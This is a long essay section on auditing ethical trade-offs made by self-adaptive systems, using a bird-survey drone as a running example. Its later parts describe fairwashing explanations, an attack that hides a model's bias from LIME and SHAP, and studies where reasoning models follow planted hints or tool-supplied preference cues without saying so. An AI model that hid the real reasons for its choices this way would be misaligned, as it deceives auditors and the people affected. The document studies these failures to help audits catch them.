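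A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the camera recorded nine minutes of residents and the software wrote "3 minutes", the false figure still gets a valid hash. A flight that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. Zhao reports an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

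### A second writer

Zhao therefore recommends that somebody outside the audited system keep a second record of every important kind of action. For the drone, the agency's cameras at the colony could record each overflight. The auditor would then compare the two records. An overflight that is on camera but not in the log suggests an omission, and a logged flight that no camera recorded suggests a fabrication or a camera fault.

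An auditor can contradict the claim "on every flight in May, the drone flew the plan with the lowest weighted total" with one reliable record of a flight along another route. To support the claim, she needs both a matching record for each flight and evidence that no flight is missing. If a storage fault destroyed one record, Zhao would call the claim undecidable and report the lost record as a separate failure.

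That is logically right, but it could reward an operator who loses unfavourable records. A US federal court may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to a party that intentionally caused the loss. A reserve's licence could contain a similar presumption, with an exception for accidental loss. Zhao leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

A second writer can confirm what happened much more easily than why. The agency's cameras can show where the drone flew but not which weights its planner used. The best available check on the weights is to fix them before the flight and replay the decision afterwards.

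### Fixing the rule in advance

Publishing the weights before the season starts is the simplest way to stop an operator from picking them after she has seen the totals. Some material should stay private, however, such as exact nest locations, which egg thieves could use, or the replies of individual households. For these, the operator can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

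1. She combines the document with a long random number and calculates a hash of the two together.
2. She sends the hash to the agency, which cannot work out the document from it.
3. When a dispute arises, she shows the agency the document and the random number.
4. The agency recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.

The random number stops anyone from guessing the contents. Without it, a resident who knew the document contained one of ten possible replies could hash all ten and see which matched.

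The operator could evade a commitment by refusing to open the envelope, or by sending several envelopes with different contents and later opening the most convenient one. The agency should therefore accept only one envelope per document each season and treat a refusal to open it as a failed audit.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator could commit to the rule, the inputs and the result, then prove that the rule produces that result from those inputs without revealing any of them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes such a system for government records, in which even the rules that the records must obey can stay secret. That much secrecy would go too far for ethical trade-offs. Residents may accept not seeing their neighbours' answers, but they need to see the weight given to footage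 in order to dispute it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026, postponed this requirement. According to Zhao, the requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to, so the requirement may never apply to a drone that counts birds.

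A log can record events automatically without recording the reasons for them. For example, a log with the entries "plan B selected", "take-off" and "landing" contains no weights, rejected plans or approvals. Zhao objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who should write them. Technical standards may add detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

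An operator who wants to defend a trade-off should therefore treat the log required by law as a minimum. Whether the people affected have a right to an explanation is a separate legal question.

### Privacy

A detailed record can harm the people it is meant to protect. To show that plan B spared the residents, the operator might keep footage of them, the times when they were at home, and a list of households that refused to be filmed. The first remedy is to store less. The planner used the figure "2 minutes of identifiable footage" and never needed the pictures, so the decision record doesn't need them either. Zhao applies the same principle to the second writer's record, which should contain only what the audit requires, with limits on access and retention.

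The audit trail must keep some personal data for a while, for example so that an auditor can check the household survey. *aiAuthZ* allows this data to be deleted later without breaking the hash chain, which exists to reveal deletions. It stores personal data in encrypted form and builds the chain from hashes of the contents, not from the encrypted data. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted data, marks the row as redacted but keeps it, and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies, and the trail still records each decision and its result.

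Once the survey answers are erased, nobody can check whether they supported the decision. The retention period therefore sets a deadline for challenging the evidence, and it should be longer than the time residents have to complain. Someone can also recover short answers by guessing them and comparing the results with the remaining hashes, unless the software adds a secret random number before hashing, as in a cryptographic commitment, and erases that number along with the data.

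### Storage

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for AI agents, recommends logging every decision, action, plan and message between agents. Such records can grow quickly. The provenance graph for the simulated traffic lights took about 36 kilobytes per simulation step, or roughly 180 megabytes for a run of 5,000 steps that lasted less than 13 minutes. At that rate, it would grow by about 20 gigabytes a day. Reynolds and colleagues conclude that a system would eventually have to prune old history.

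A record of the reasons for a decision takes up far less space than raw data. The record for plan B would fill a few kilobytes, while the video and sensor readings from the same flight could fill many gigabytes. An operator short of space should delete raw data first and keep the decision records.

She could also keep full records only for decisions that involve a trade-off. The software can check whether the chosen plan is worse than some admissible alternative on at least one ethical value. Choosing plan B involves a trade-off because it covers less of the area than plan A. If the chosen plan is at least as good as every alternative on every value, a short entry is probably enough. But the check depends on which values the designers chose to measure, so an auditor should occasionally review a sample of the decisions that got short entries.

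### Response time

Recording can also slow a system down. In the longest traffic-light runs, collecting provenance increased running time by 0.7% to 1.6%, depending on the database. The controller's memory use rose much more, from about 15 MB to between 127 and 228 MB. These figures don't show the longest delay to any single decision, which matters for a drone that has to avoid a bird.

Reynolds and colleagues designed their software so that the controller only sends short messages to a queue, and another program, which can run on a different machine, builds the graph. This keeps most of the work away from the controller, but a crash could destroy the messages still in the queue, which are the ones an investigator would need most. A drone could save the options, scores, rule version and result before it acts, and record the detailed provenance later. In an emergency even that might take too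 long, and the record would then have to show that the drone acted before saving its reasons.

Explaining the decision to people can wait a little longer. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* includes a rule that requires the network of body sensors to explain each adaptation within two minutes of carrying it out. The limit seems sensible for a patient whose monitoring has just changed. But the rule only requires an explanation, so a message reading "settings updated" could satisfy it. Two minutes is also long enough for software to compose a rationalisation. The explanation should therefore draw on the reasons the system saved when it made the choice.

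## When a justification is defensible

A complete and tamper-proof record can still contain a bad justification. A justification is defensible when it is faithful, rests on supported premises and survives informed challenge. An auditor could check this with five tests, which are a proposal and not an established standard:

1. The stated reasons determined the choice.
2. The premises had support at the time.
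3. The conclusion survives reasonable changes in the premises.
4. The system treated like cases alike.
5. Nobody arranged the list of options to favour the result.

A justification can pass any four of these tests and fail the fifth:

| Test | A justification that fails only this test |
|---|---|
| Determining reasons | The planner picks the cheapest route, and a separate program writes that it protected the nests |
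| Supported premises | The forecast comes from a model that biologists built for gulls, but the colony consists of terns |
| Reasonable changes | The plan wins by the stated weights but loses if one of them rises by 2% |
| Like cases | Two hamlets are alike, but someone gave footage of the second a lower weight |
| List of options | The operator limited the search to routes where her favourite plan was easily the best |

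The test of supported premises depends on what people could have known when the drone chose. According to Babic and colleagues, judges in US federal appeals typically treat the facts found at trial as "frozen". An auditor should likewise ignore anything that became known after 06:41. But a trial court hears both sides before it finds the facts, whereas the drone's operator compiled her record alone, so the auditor should also ask what she could easily have learned. If a warden had emailed a new nest count on 13 May and nobody loaded it, the older count was a poor premise even though it was the only one the system had.

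Plan B's lead over plan A can disappear under reasonable changes, either within the range of the nest forecast or within the range of area weights that people found acceptable. If a choice had to survive every such change, no close choice would be defensible, yet the drone still has to fly one of the plans. The operator should instead claim less. She can defend the claim that B was best on the central forecast, but not the claim that A would have been wrong. She should also record whether there was time to count the nests again.

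Babic and colleagues give an example about treating like cases alike. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and most of them turn out to be white. It then switches to treating the poorest, most of whom are Black, so the overall figures look balanced. Babic and colleagues think the process may still be objectionable. At the very least, the hospital should disclose the switch and its reason, and that reason may itself need justification. The same would apply to an operator who filmed one hamlet heavily in May and the other in June. To check for hidden differences in treatment, an auditor can swap the hamlets' names in the planner's input without changing any scores. If the plan changes, the planner is using something that the stated rule does not mention.

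### Removing a reason and rerunning

To test whether a stated reason determined the choice, an auditor can set its weight to zero, replay the decision and see whether the plan changes. For the flight of 14 May, the totals would be:

| Weight set to zero | A | B | C | D | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 25 | 31 | 31 | B |
| Footage | 22 | 23 | 25 | 28 | A |
| Nests | 14 | 22 | 19 | 25 | A |
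| Area | 28 | 5 | 18 | 9 | B |

Removing either the footage or the nests reverses the choice, so a record that listed only wildlife would be incomplete. Coverage counted against B, so removing it does not change the choice.

Removing one reason at a time can miss reasons that mattered. If the area weight had been 0.4, B would win by 13 to 29.6. It would still win without footage, by 11 to 19.6, and without nests, by 10 to 11.6, so each reason would seem irrelevant when removed alone. But if the auditor removes both, A wins by 1.6 to 8. Either reason was enough to select B, so the auditor also has to remove reasons in combination. The number of combinations grows from seven with three reasons to 1,023 with ten.

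The result also depends on which plans are on the list. If someone had left out plan A, B would still win without the footage, by 23 to C's 25, and the record that named only wildlife would seem complete. The choice would also look safer, because the area weight could rise to about 1.86, instead of 1.44, before another plan won. The auditor should therefore check the list first. She can give the planner more time to search, add a plan of her own, or compare the list with those from earlier flights.

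It takes almost no effort to remove one reason from a planner that adds up weighted scores and rerun it, so there is little excuse for not doing so. Babic and colleagues would object that this holds a machine to a stricter standard than judges, whose real reasons may be hidden even from themselves. It does, but nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one reason removed.

The rerun cannot reveal that an operator saw the totals, raised the area weight to 1.5 and ran the planner again, because the planner did use 1.5. The system should therefore log every planner run, including those that did not lead to a flight. An auditor should also question a weight that lies just past the point where the choice reverses.

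### Defensible decisions and good results

The outcome of a decision doesn't determine whether it was defensible. If the drone flies plan B and a gust that no forecast had predicted pushes it over the colony, where it disturbs six nests, the choice was still defensible given what the operator could have known. If a planner that ignores birds sends the drone straight over the colony on the morning after the terns have left, the choice is indefensible even though no nests are disturbed. A reviewer who already knows about the six nests may think the danger was more obvious than it was. She could avoid this by applying the five tests before she reads the outcome entry.

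Results are still evidence about the premises, especially over many decisions. In a version of the flu example, Babic and colleagues imagine that treating the sickest first leads the hospital to refuse Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule is working as intended if the white patients are sicker, but it is failing to find the sickest if doctors have more trouble detecting the illness in Black patients. Similarly, if flights past one hamlet keep recording more footage than the planner predicted, the map of houses is probably wrong there. Once the operator has had time to notice this, later decisions that rely on the map lack support, though earlier ones remain defensible.

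### Choosing which true statement to give

A justification can mislead even when every statement in it is true. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant, "If you had belonged to that group, you would have received the loan." It could instead say that the applicant would have received the loan with twice the income. That may also be true, but it hides the discrimination and deprives the applicant of grounds to contest the decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains that this is possible because several such explanations can be valid for the same decision.

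The sample record for plan B allows selective reporting. It gives the thresholds at which the area weight and the nest forecast would have reversed the choice, but omits that plan A would also have won with a nest weight below 1.6 or a footage weight below one eighth. An operator who wanted to avoid a debate about the nest weight could leave out its threshold. The software should list every threshold automatically so that nobody can choose which ones to report.

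### Fairwashing

A riskier method is to explain a complicated model with a simple one that resembles it but looks fairer. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how a company could do this systematically. They first trained ordinary prediction models on two datasets known to be biased. One model predicts who earns more than $50,000, using the Adult Income data on 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. The other predicts who will reoffend within two years, using data on 6,167 offenders in Florida.

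Their program, LaundryML, then searched for rule lists, which are short series of if-then rules that a person can read. It looked for lists with the lowest score on this formula:

score = (1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

Here "error" is how often the list disagrees with the original model, and K is the number of rules. "Unfairness" is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often they receive a favourable prediction. The person running the program sets β, which is how much a fair appearance counts against accuracy, and λ, which penalises long lists. LaundryML produced 50 lists for each setting. From those with at most half of the original model's unfairness, the researchers picked the one that agreed with the model most often:

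| | Adult Income | Florida offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the original model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Agreement between the two | 90.8% | 74.8% |

FairML, an auditing tool that ranks attributes by importance, placed sex second in the original income model and last in the rule list.

Fairwashing individual decisions was even easier. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and for whom it had treated similar men and women unequally. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that also rejected her but showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her.

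The experiments show that fairwashing is possible, but they don't show that companies do it. The list for the Florida data would also be an unconvincing explanation of the model, since their predictions differ for about one person in four. But the income list's predictions differ from the model's for fewer than one in ten, which an auditor might accept for the sake of simplicity.

In the 2019 experiments, detection seemed possible because the lists tended to match the original model slightly less well on people outside the group they were made for. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, reported that fairwashed explanations can work for new people and even for other models, and concluded that detection will be difficult in practice. One proposed check compares how well the simple model matches the original in different groups. Large differences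 are suspicious, but an honest simplification also produces some. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* reports that, in general, nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing.

A related attack hides a model's bias from LIME, the explanation tool described earlier, and from a similar tool called SHAP. Both tools test a model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data, so the model can be made to behave in a biased way on real data and differently on the altered inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduced the attack and tested AXE, a measure of explanation quality. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one known attack.

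Removing reasons has the same weakness. If an auditor gives a learned planner a colony with no birds in mid-May, the planner may react to the strange input rather than to the missing birds. The auditor's changes should therefore produce situations the drone could encounter.

An operator could fairwash a learned planner by fitting a simple rule, such as "avoid nests, then avoid houses", to its past flights. The rule might match nine flights in ten even though the planner was avoiding the hamlet that complained most. An auditor should accept a simple rule as the justification only if the drone used that rule to choose its route.

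### When a language model gives the reasons

Researchers have also started to use language models in adaptation loops. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) sorts this work by the parts of the MAPE-K loop, and *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) cites projects in which language models handle unexpected situations, refine safety rules or explain a robot's plans. A language model has no weight for footage that an auditor could set to zero. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text looks like a ready-made justification.

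Researchers commonly test such text by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it when it follows the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8%, in neither. An auditor who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

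Hints in the question are a convenient test, but a drone's planner would get most of its information from sensors, files and other programs. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source makes a difference. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, including one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also indicated the user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a program that fetches emails. In both places, this information appeared either as a plain summary or as raw material.

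Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the user's preference. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning included a decision to follow it, since reasoning can mention a preference without including that decision. For all 15 models, the reasoning included the decision less often when the information came from a tool, and also less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. As a share of all answers, those that followed the preference without stating that decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools.

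Telling the models to name the source of everything that shaped their answers did not solve the problem. It narrowed the gap in openness between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

A second language model that read the whole exchange could tell only moderately well which answers had followed the preference, scoring 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including the reasoning text raised this score by at most 0.02 when the preference came in the user's message, and had no measurable benefit when it came from a tool.

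Gema and colleagues measured what models report, but did not test whether the reported reasoning produced the answer. They used a language model to label the texts, and a second model agreed with its labels substantially but not completely. All the models they tested have published weights, so closed commercial models may behave differently. Still, the pattern held for every model tested, and it was worst in the conditions most like a drone's.

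Reasoning text can also contain steps that the model itself would reject. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers showed models their own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its solutions where people had confirmed an illogical shortcut. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. This evidence is thin, because the model also marked a step this way in 40 of the other 56 solutions. Auditors could not rely on this method alone, because it would raise too many false alarms.

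*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own decisions help people or programs predict what those models will do, and contain information that an outsider could not get by watching inputs and outputs. It also found that some explanations were highly misleading. An average gain in prediction helps in deciding whether to keep a system in service, but it does not show that the explanation of one disputed flight is accurate.

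According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process worked. Better models may not remove this reason for doubting the explanation. The paper also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. An operator who asks for reasons only during an audit may therefore be examining a different decision from the one the drone acted on.

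Reasoning text is better evidence that a bad reason affected a decision than that none did. If the text includes "the residents here rarely complain, so filming them is fine", the auditor has good grounds to investigate. If it mentions only terns, she has learned little about whether the likelihood of complaints affected the decision.

To find out, she has to change the inputs. Suppose the model picked plan B "to protect the terns", and its files included an email mentioning that the reserve's chairman lives in the nearest hamlet. She could run the request 100 times with the email and 100 times without it, because the model may answer differently each time. If it picks B 90 times with the email and 40 times without, the email influenced the choice and the justification left that out. This would show a tendency, but it could not prove that the email decided the flight on 14 May.

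### Letting the model propose and a procedure decide

A common reply is that a language model's reasons don't matter if it only proposes plans and a separate, replayable procedure chooses among them. If a language model had suggested the drone's five plans, the height limit and the weighted sum would still have selected B, and an auditor could repeat the calculation.

Arya and colleagues built a system along these lines. In their main example, a simulated robot has to visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle, and its steps sometimes slip sideways. A language model writes a list of rules for the robot, such as preferring moves that bring it closer to its goal without any risk of slipping into the obstacle's path. A model checker then calculates the worst-case probability of success on the given map. The robot must reach each place with probability at least 0.8 and avoid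 the obstacle on each stretch with probability at least 0.7. The system uses only lists that pass. In one example, it rejects a list that scores 0.793 because the threshold is 0.8, even if the list looks sensible.

The checking was clearly necessary, because Claude Haiku 5.5's first drafts passed only 76% and 43% of the time on two sets of new maps, most of them larger than those the model had seen. After the model received the checker's results and a program made small repairs, the pass rates rose to 91% and 89%. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while producing a new one took about 13 minutes, so a drone could check its rules before take-off but could not wait for new ones in the air.

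This arrangement solves part of the faithfulness problem. The robot follows the rules on the list, so the rule that allowed a move is a real reason for that move, regardless of how the language model came up with the rule. But the experiments included no ethical trade-offs, and the approach has limits that matter for such trade-offs.

A list that passes a threshold may not be the best option, because the system keeps its current list for as long as it passes, without comparing it with others. Two lists might both keep footage under five minutes, one by filming the two hamlets equally and the other by filming only the poorer one. The checker would accept either, and the language model would determine which one the system used.

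A procedure that compares options can choose only from those it receives. If the language model never proposes a route like plan A, the list will favour B even though the calculation is correct. The operator could reduce this risk by adding plans from a conventional search, or from the residents and the conservation agency.

The language model may also supply the facts. If it summarises the residents' letters as "little concern about filming" and the operator sets the footage weight based on that summary, the replay will repeat any mistake in it. Arya and colleagues likewise note that their guarantees hold only if the model of the environment is exact.

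Whether a justification is defensible also depends on the terms its rules can use. Arya and colleagues wrote these terms by hand, such as "closer" and "risky", and would like language models to do this in future. If the vocabulary has no term for a resident, no rule can protect one, and the checker will not detect the omission.

Even when the procedure works well, operators may ask a language model to turn the result into a letter to the residents. For plan B, the model could easily write a warm paragraph about nesting terns and leave out the footage. Someone needs to check the letter against the decision record, including for reasons the letter omits.

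## When a trade-off is legitimate

A resident who finds nothing wrong in the record for plan B can still ask who gave the reserve's director the right to set the weights. Her question is about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when someone with proper authority makes it through a procedure that the people affected have reason to accept and can contest.

Legitimacy matters most when the merits of the options do not settle the choice. The drone's forecasts supported plan A, B or C depending on which reasonable rule was applied, so some people will have to live with a rule they would not have chosen. Telling them that the rule is right will not help, because they dispute that it is.

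### Legitimate, correct and accepted

A good choice can still be illegitimate. Suppose the director has approved a rule that maximises coverage, but a programmer at the company that maintains the software secretly adds an update that puts nests first, because he or she is fond of terns. The drone flies plan B, and biologists later agree that B was best for the reserve. The programmer still had no authority over the reserve's priorities, and the people who might have objected did not know that anything had changed. The same programmer could later change the rule again as a favour to a neighbour who dislikes drones.

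A poor choice can be legitimate. The reserve might invite residents, farmers and biologists to a meeting, show them the forecasts and let everyone speak. If they vote to put coverage first for one season and review the rule in the autumn, the operator is entitled to fly plan A over the nesting birds, even if this is a mistake. A biologist who objects should press for an earlier review instead of tampering with the drone. There are limits to what a vote can authorise. The meeting could not waive the height limit or decide to film one unpopular family all day.

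Acceptance also differs from legitimacy. Residents may put up with the flights because nobody told them about the camera, and a farmer who lost a fair vote may never accept the result. Autili and colleagues plan user studies of "perceived legitimacy", which would measure acceptance. Such studies can reveal grievances that engineers missed, but participants might also rate the programmer's unauthorised update very highly.

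### Reasons that everyone could accept

One way to make a trade-off legitimate is to justify it by reasons that everyone affected could accept. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) develops this idea from the example of a bank whose software refuses a loan. The applicant asks for a justification, and the bank explains how the system works and why it suits the purpose. If she finds the answer inadequate, the bank may have to reconsider or face a sanction.

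This leaves open whose standards determine whether the answer was adequate. Using the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, but using the applicant's would let a person with unusual views reject even an accurate and responsible system.

Binns looks for a solution in public reason, an idea that John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas revived in political philosophy. It requires that common rules be justifiable by principles that all reasonable people share. Binns borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing atheists even if the Pope had direct access to God's will. The argument is that a rule based on a contested belief subjects people who reject the belief to the will of those who hold it.

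The director could defend the nests-first rule by pointing out that disturbed terns may abandon their eggs and that needless harm to wildlife is wrong, but not by saying that terns are sacred. On some accounts, public reason also applies to factual claims, so she could rely on widely accepted science about terns but not on a private hunch.

The requirement also applies to people who complain. Binns imagines a man who used to get housing easily because landlords favoured his religion. He has no public reason to object when new software removes that advantage. The same would be true of a landowner whose garden the drone used to avoid because he was the chairman's friend. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) similarly argue in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* that calling an algorithm biased can amount to a demand that others correct it or compensate its victims,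 and that such a demand needs its own public justification.

Shared principles are too general to settle most trade-offs. Farmers, residents and biologists can all agree that wildlife, privacy and research matter, but a weight of 3 for each nest does not follow from that. Area weights of 1 and 1.5 both fit the shared principles, yet they select different plans. An operator could also dismiss her critics as unreasonable, and philosophers disagree about who counts as unreasonable. Binns calls public reason "a partial answer" and expects its principles to emerge from deliberation between equal citizens. I think public reason works well for ruling out some defences of the weights, but it cannot determine what the weights should be.

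Binns also considers whether the requirement is redundant, since democratic laws should already have met it. He replies that legislators cannot foresee how a system will evolve, and that having to account for a particular system forces its owner to spell out its goals and limits. This reply applies especially well to soft ethics, where the law leaves the choice open. The owner of a planner that nobody can interpret may be unable to meet the requirement. Binns suggests that if an owner can say only that a neural network produced the result, we may decide that the justification fails by default.

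### A fair way to decide

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a similar problem in health care. Insurers and public health services have to refuse some treatments, although people disagree about the principles that should govern refusals. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what a fair procedure for such decisions would look like. Their answer, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

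- Publicity: the decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: those reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the decision.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: some form of regulation ensures that the other three conditions hold.

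This approach is attractive because people who cannot agree on how much weight to give a nest may still agree on how to decide it. Published reasons also build up a record against which later decisions can be checked. If the reserve put nests first last year because terns were declining, it should explain what has changed before it puts coverage first this year.

The sample record for plan B falls well short of these conditions. It establishes who had authority by showing that the director approved the weights on 2 March, but not that she published her reasons, that anyone could appeal, or that an outside body would have noticed if appeals were impossible.

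A procedure can meet all four conditions and still leave residents with little influence. Three officials could set the weights without any residents present, then publish sensible reasons and hear appeals. Appeals help mainly those who have the time and confidence to make them. The relevance condition also depends on who counts as fair-minded, which is as hard to settle as who counts as reasonable.

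Unlike a health insurer, a self-adaptive system may have to make a trade-off when nobody can meet to discuss it, such as at 06:41. The reserve could decide in advance how far the software may move the weights. If it allowed any footage weight between 0.5 and 2, plan B would win throughout that range on the figures used so far. The area weight needs more care, because plan A overtakes plan B at 1.44. A workable rule might let the software change a weight by itself unless the change would switch plans, in which case a person would have to approve it. If nobody could approve it in time, the drone would keep the old weights. Small changes could still add up, so the software should compare each new weight with the one that people last approved.

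### Agreement through negotiation

Autili and colleagues want systems to negotiate ethical trade-offs among the people they affect. People usually know their own interests better than a committee does, and negotiation lets them trade something they care little about for something they care about more. The residents might accept plan A in August if the drone blurs faces and stays away from the houses on Sundays. Fixed weights would not have produced that bargain. The people who agreed to it also have less ground for complaint afterwards.

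But Autili and colleagues point out that negotiation itself raises ethical questions. Its legitimacy depends on who takes part, how people are represented, what information they receive and which protocol they follow. In the drone example, much can depend on the protocol. Suppose a farmer who wants the widest coverage negotiates with residents who want the least footage and a conservation agency that wants the fewest disturbed nests.

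| Protocol | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote between A and B | B, by two to one |
| Unanimous agreement, or else last year's plan A continues | A, if the farmer holds out |
| Unanimous agreement, or else no flight | No flight, if the residents or the agency would like that best |
| Majority vote between A and B, after a research institute that wants coverage gets a seat | A tie |

Each party's preferences were the same in every row. Whoever designed the protocol had already made much of the decision, so the design needs its own justification, which the negotiation cannot provide.

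Paying people for their consent creates another problem. According to Autili and colleagues, existing automated negotiation deals mainly with prices, and even some work on privacy has people exchange personal data for payment. If the operator offered each household €50 to accept filming, the poorest households would find it hardest to refuse. Their agreement would be real, but it would be better evidence of their finances than of whether the filming was acceptable.

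### Which decisions belong to whom

Boltz and colleagues distinguish between individuals, communities and society as a whole. Communities can be informal or organised. Nations and regions count as communities with the authority to make rules. In their architecture, software called a Connector represents a person's preferences and stays entirely under that person's control.

One of their examples is a patient in a hospital emergency department who chooses to lower his own priority in favour of elderly patients. He can give up his place because it is his, but his Connector could not give up anyone else's. The levels can show in a similar way who has authority over each part of the drone's trade-off:

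- An individual resident can decide whether to accept identifiable footage of herself in her own garden.
- The village can decide together about things its members share, such as noise over the common.
- Society decides on airspace rules and the legal protection of birds, which neither the resident nor the village can waive.

The levels overlap in practice. A flight over one garden may film the garden next door, so one household's consent is not enough for that route. But if one refusal blocked the whole survey, a single household would control a decision that also belongs to the village. Switching the camera off over the refusing household's garden could satisfy both the household and the village, though the survey would miss some data.

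Delegating consent to software also has a drawback. Boltz and colleagues imagine people and systems reacting to changes "without requiring explicit awareness, formal approvals", or worry about the consequences. That would spare residents many messages. But if a resident never learns that her Connector accepted five more minutes of filming, her agreement does little to make the filming legitimate. The same design gives her access to outcomes and explanations and lets her intervene, so she could at least object later. For large changes, the Connector should have to ask her first.

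### People who never reply, and birds that cannot

Autili and colleagues ask how to account for affected people who cannot or do not take part. In the hamlet of ten households described earlier, three never replied to the survey about filming, and the rest voted five to two in favour. Filming passes if the protocol requires a majority of replies, but fails if it requires a majority of all households, which is six. The operator should therefore set the rule before counting, as with the weights.

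She should also find out why the three did not reply. A household that received a letter in the wrong language has had no chance to take part. Households that ignored three letters and a visit have had several, so it is reasonable to let the others' decision stand on shared matters such as noise. But the operator cannot treat their silence as permission to film them in their gardens, because each household decides that for itself. Keeping the camera off over those gardens until they answer would reduce coverage only slightly.

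The birds need someone to represent them, ideally someone with no stake in the survey data. The conservation agency is the obvious candidate, but it may use the data. If it does, it gains from plan A's extra coverage and has a reason to accept more disturbance than the birds' interests justify. The birds also cannot dismiss a representative who serves them badly, so people have to judge the agency by results, such as how many chicks fledge.

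A representative should also accept harm to those it represents only in return for something that benefits them. The agency might accept four more disturbed nests in return for a fence that keeps foxes out of the colony, because the fence would benefit the terns, but it should not accept them in return for a new office. Since the birds cannot refuse a bad deal, the reserve could set a non-negotiable limit on disturbance before the talks begin.

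### Settling disagreement by argument

Software can also look for agreement by comparing arguments, much as the value-based frameworks described earlier do. Beishui Liao, Pere Pardo, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre (2023) propose such a component in *The Jiminy Advisor*, named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. It represents each stakeholder's moral views as a set of norms. When those norms recommend incompatible actions, it tries three methods in order:

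1. It checks how the stakeholders' arguments bear on one another, since one may already defeat another.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms, because together they may support an argument that nobody could have made alone.
3. If the dilemma remains, it applies rules that determine whose view takes priority in the circumstances.

In the drone's case, the residents might object to footage of their homes, and the operator might show that the camera will be off there. That would settle the matter at the first step. If not, the residents' norm against filming people at home and an agency rule that closes the northern track in May might together show that a northern route films nobody.

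The advantage of the first two methods is that they may resolve a conflict without ranking the people involved. The third raises the question of authority again, because someone has to write the rule that the residents prevail near houses and the agency prevails near nests. An auditor should therefore check which method settled the conflict. Even at the first step, any agreement is between formal models of the stakeholders, who may never have seen the arguments themselves. A resident whose views are modelled badly may be overruled because of that error.

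Negotiation is good for the drone's local arrangements, such as which gardens to avoid, where the people affected can speak for themselves. A public procedure with appeals is better for setting the weights for a whole season, because they also affect birds, walkers and households that never reply. In both cases, public reason limits which justifications anyone may offer.

### Contesting a decision

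A right to object is of little use unless the operator has decided who may object, what information they may see, and what happens if they are right.

Anyone the drone filmed or disturbed should be able to challenge the flight, including a walker who passed through once. She cannot challenge a flight she doesn't know about, so the operator should publish flight times and put up signs on the paths. The agency or another representative should be able to challenge it on the birds' behalf. Farmers who rely on the data also have an interest, since plan B left a fifth of the area unsurveyed.

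A resident needs to see the constraints, the options with their scores, the selection rule, who approved it, and every threshold at which the choice would have reversed. She should not see exact nest locations or her neighbours' survey answers. An independent reviewer should see everything and be able to apply the five tests of a defensible justification. Boltz and colleagues give the auditor's role to a neutral institution, such as a state-authorised body or, in their hospital example, an ethics committee. Without such an auditor, the operator would judge complaints against herself.

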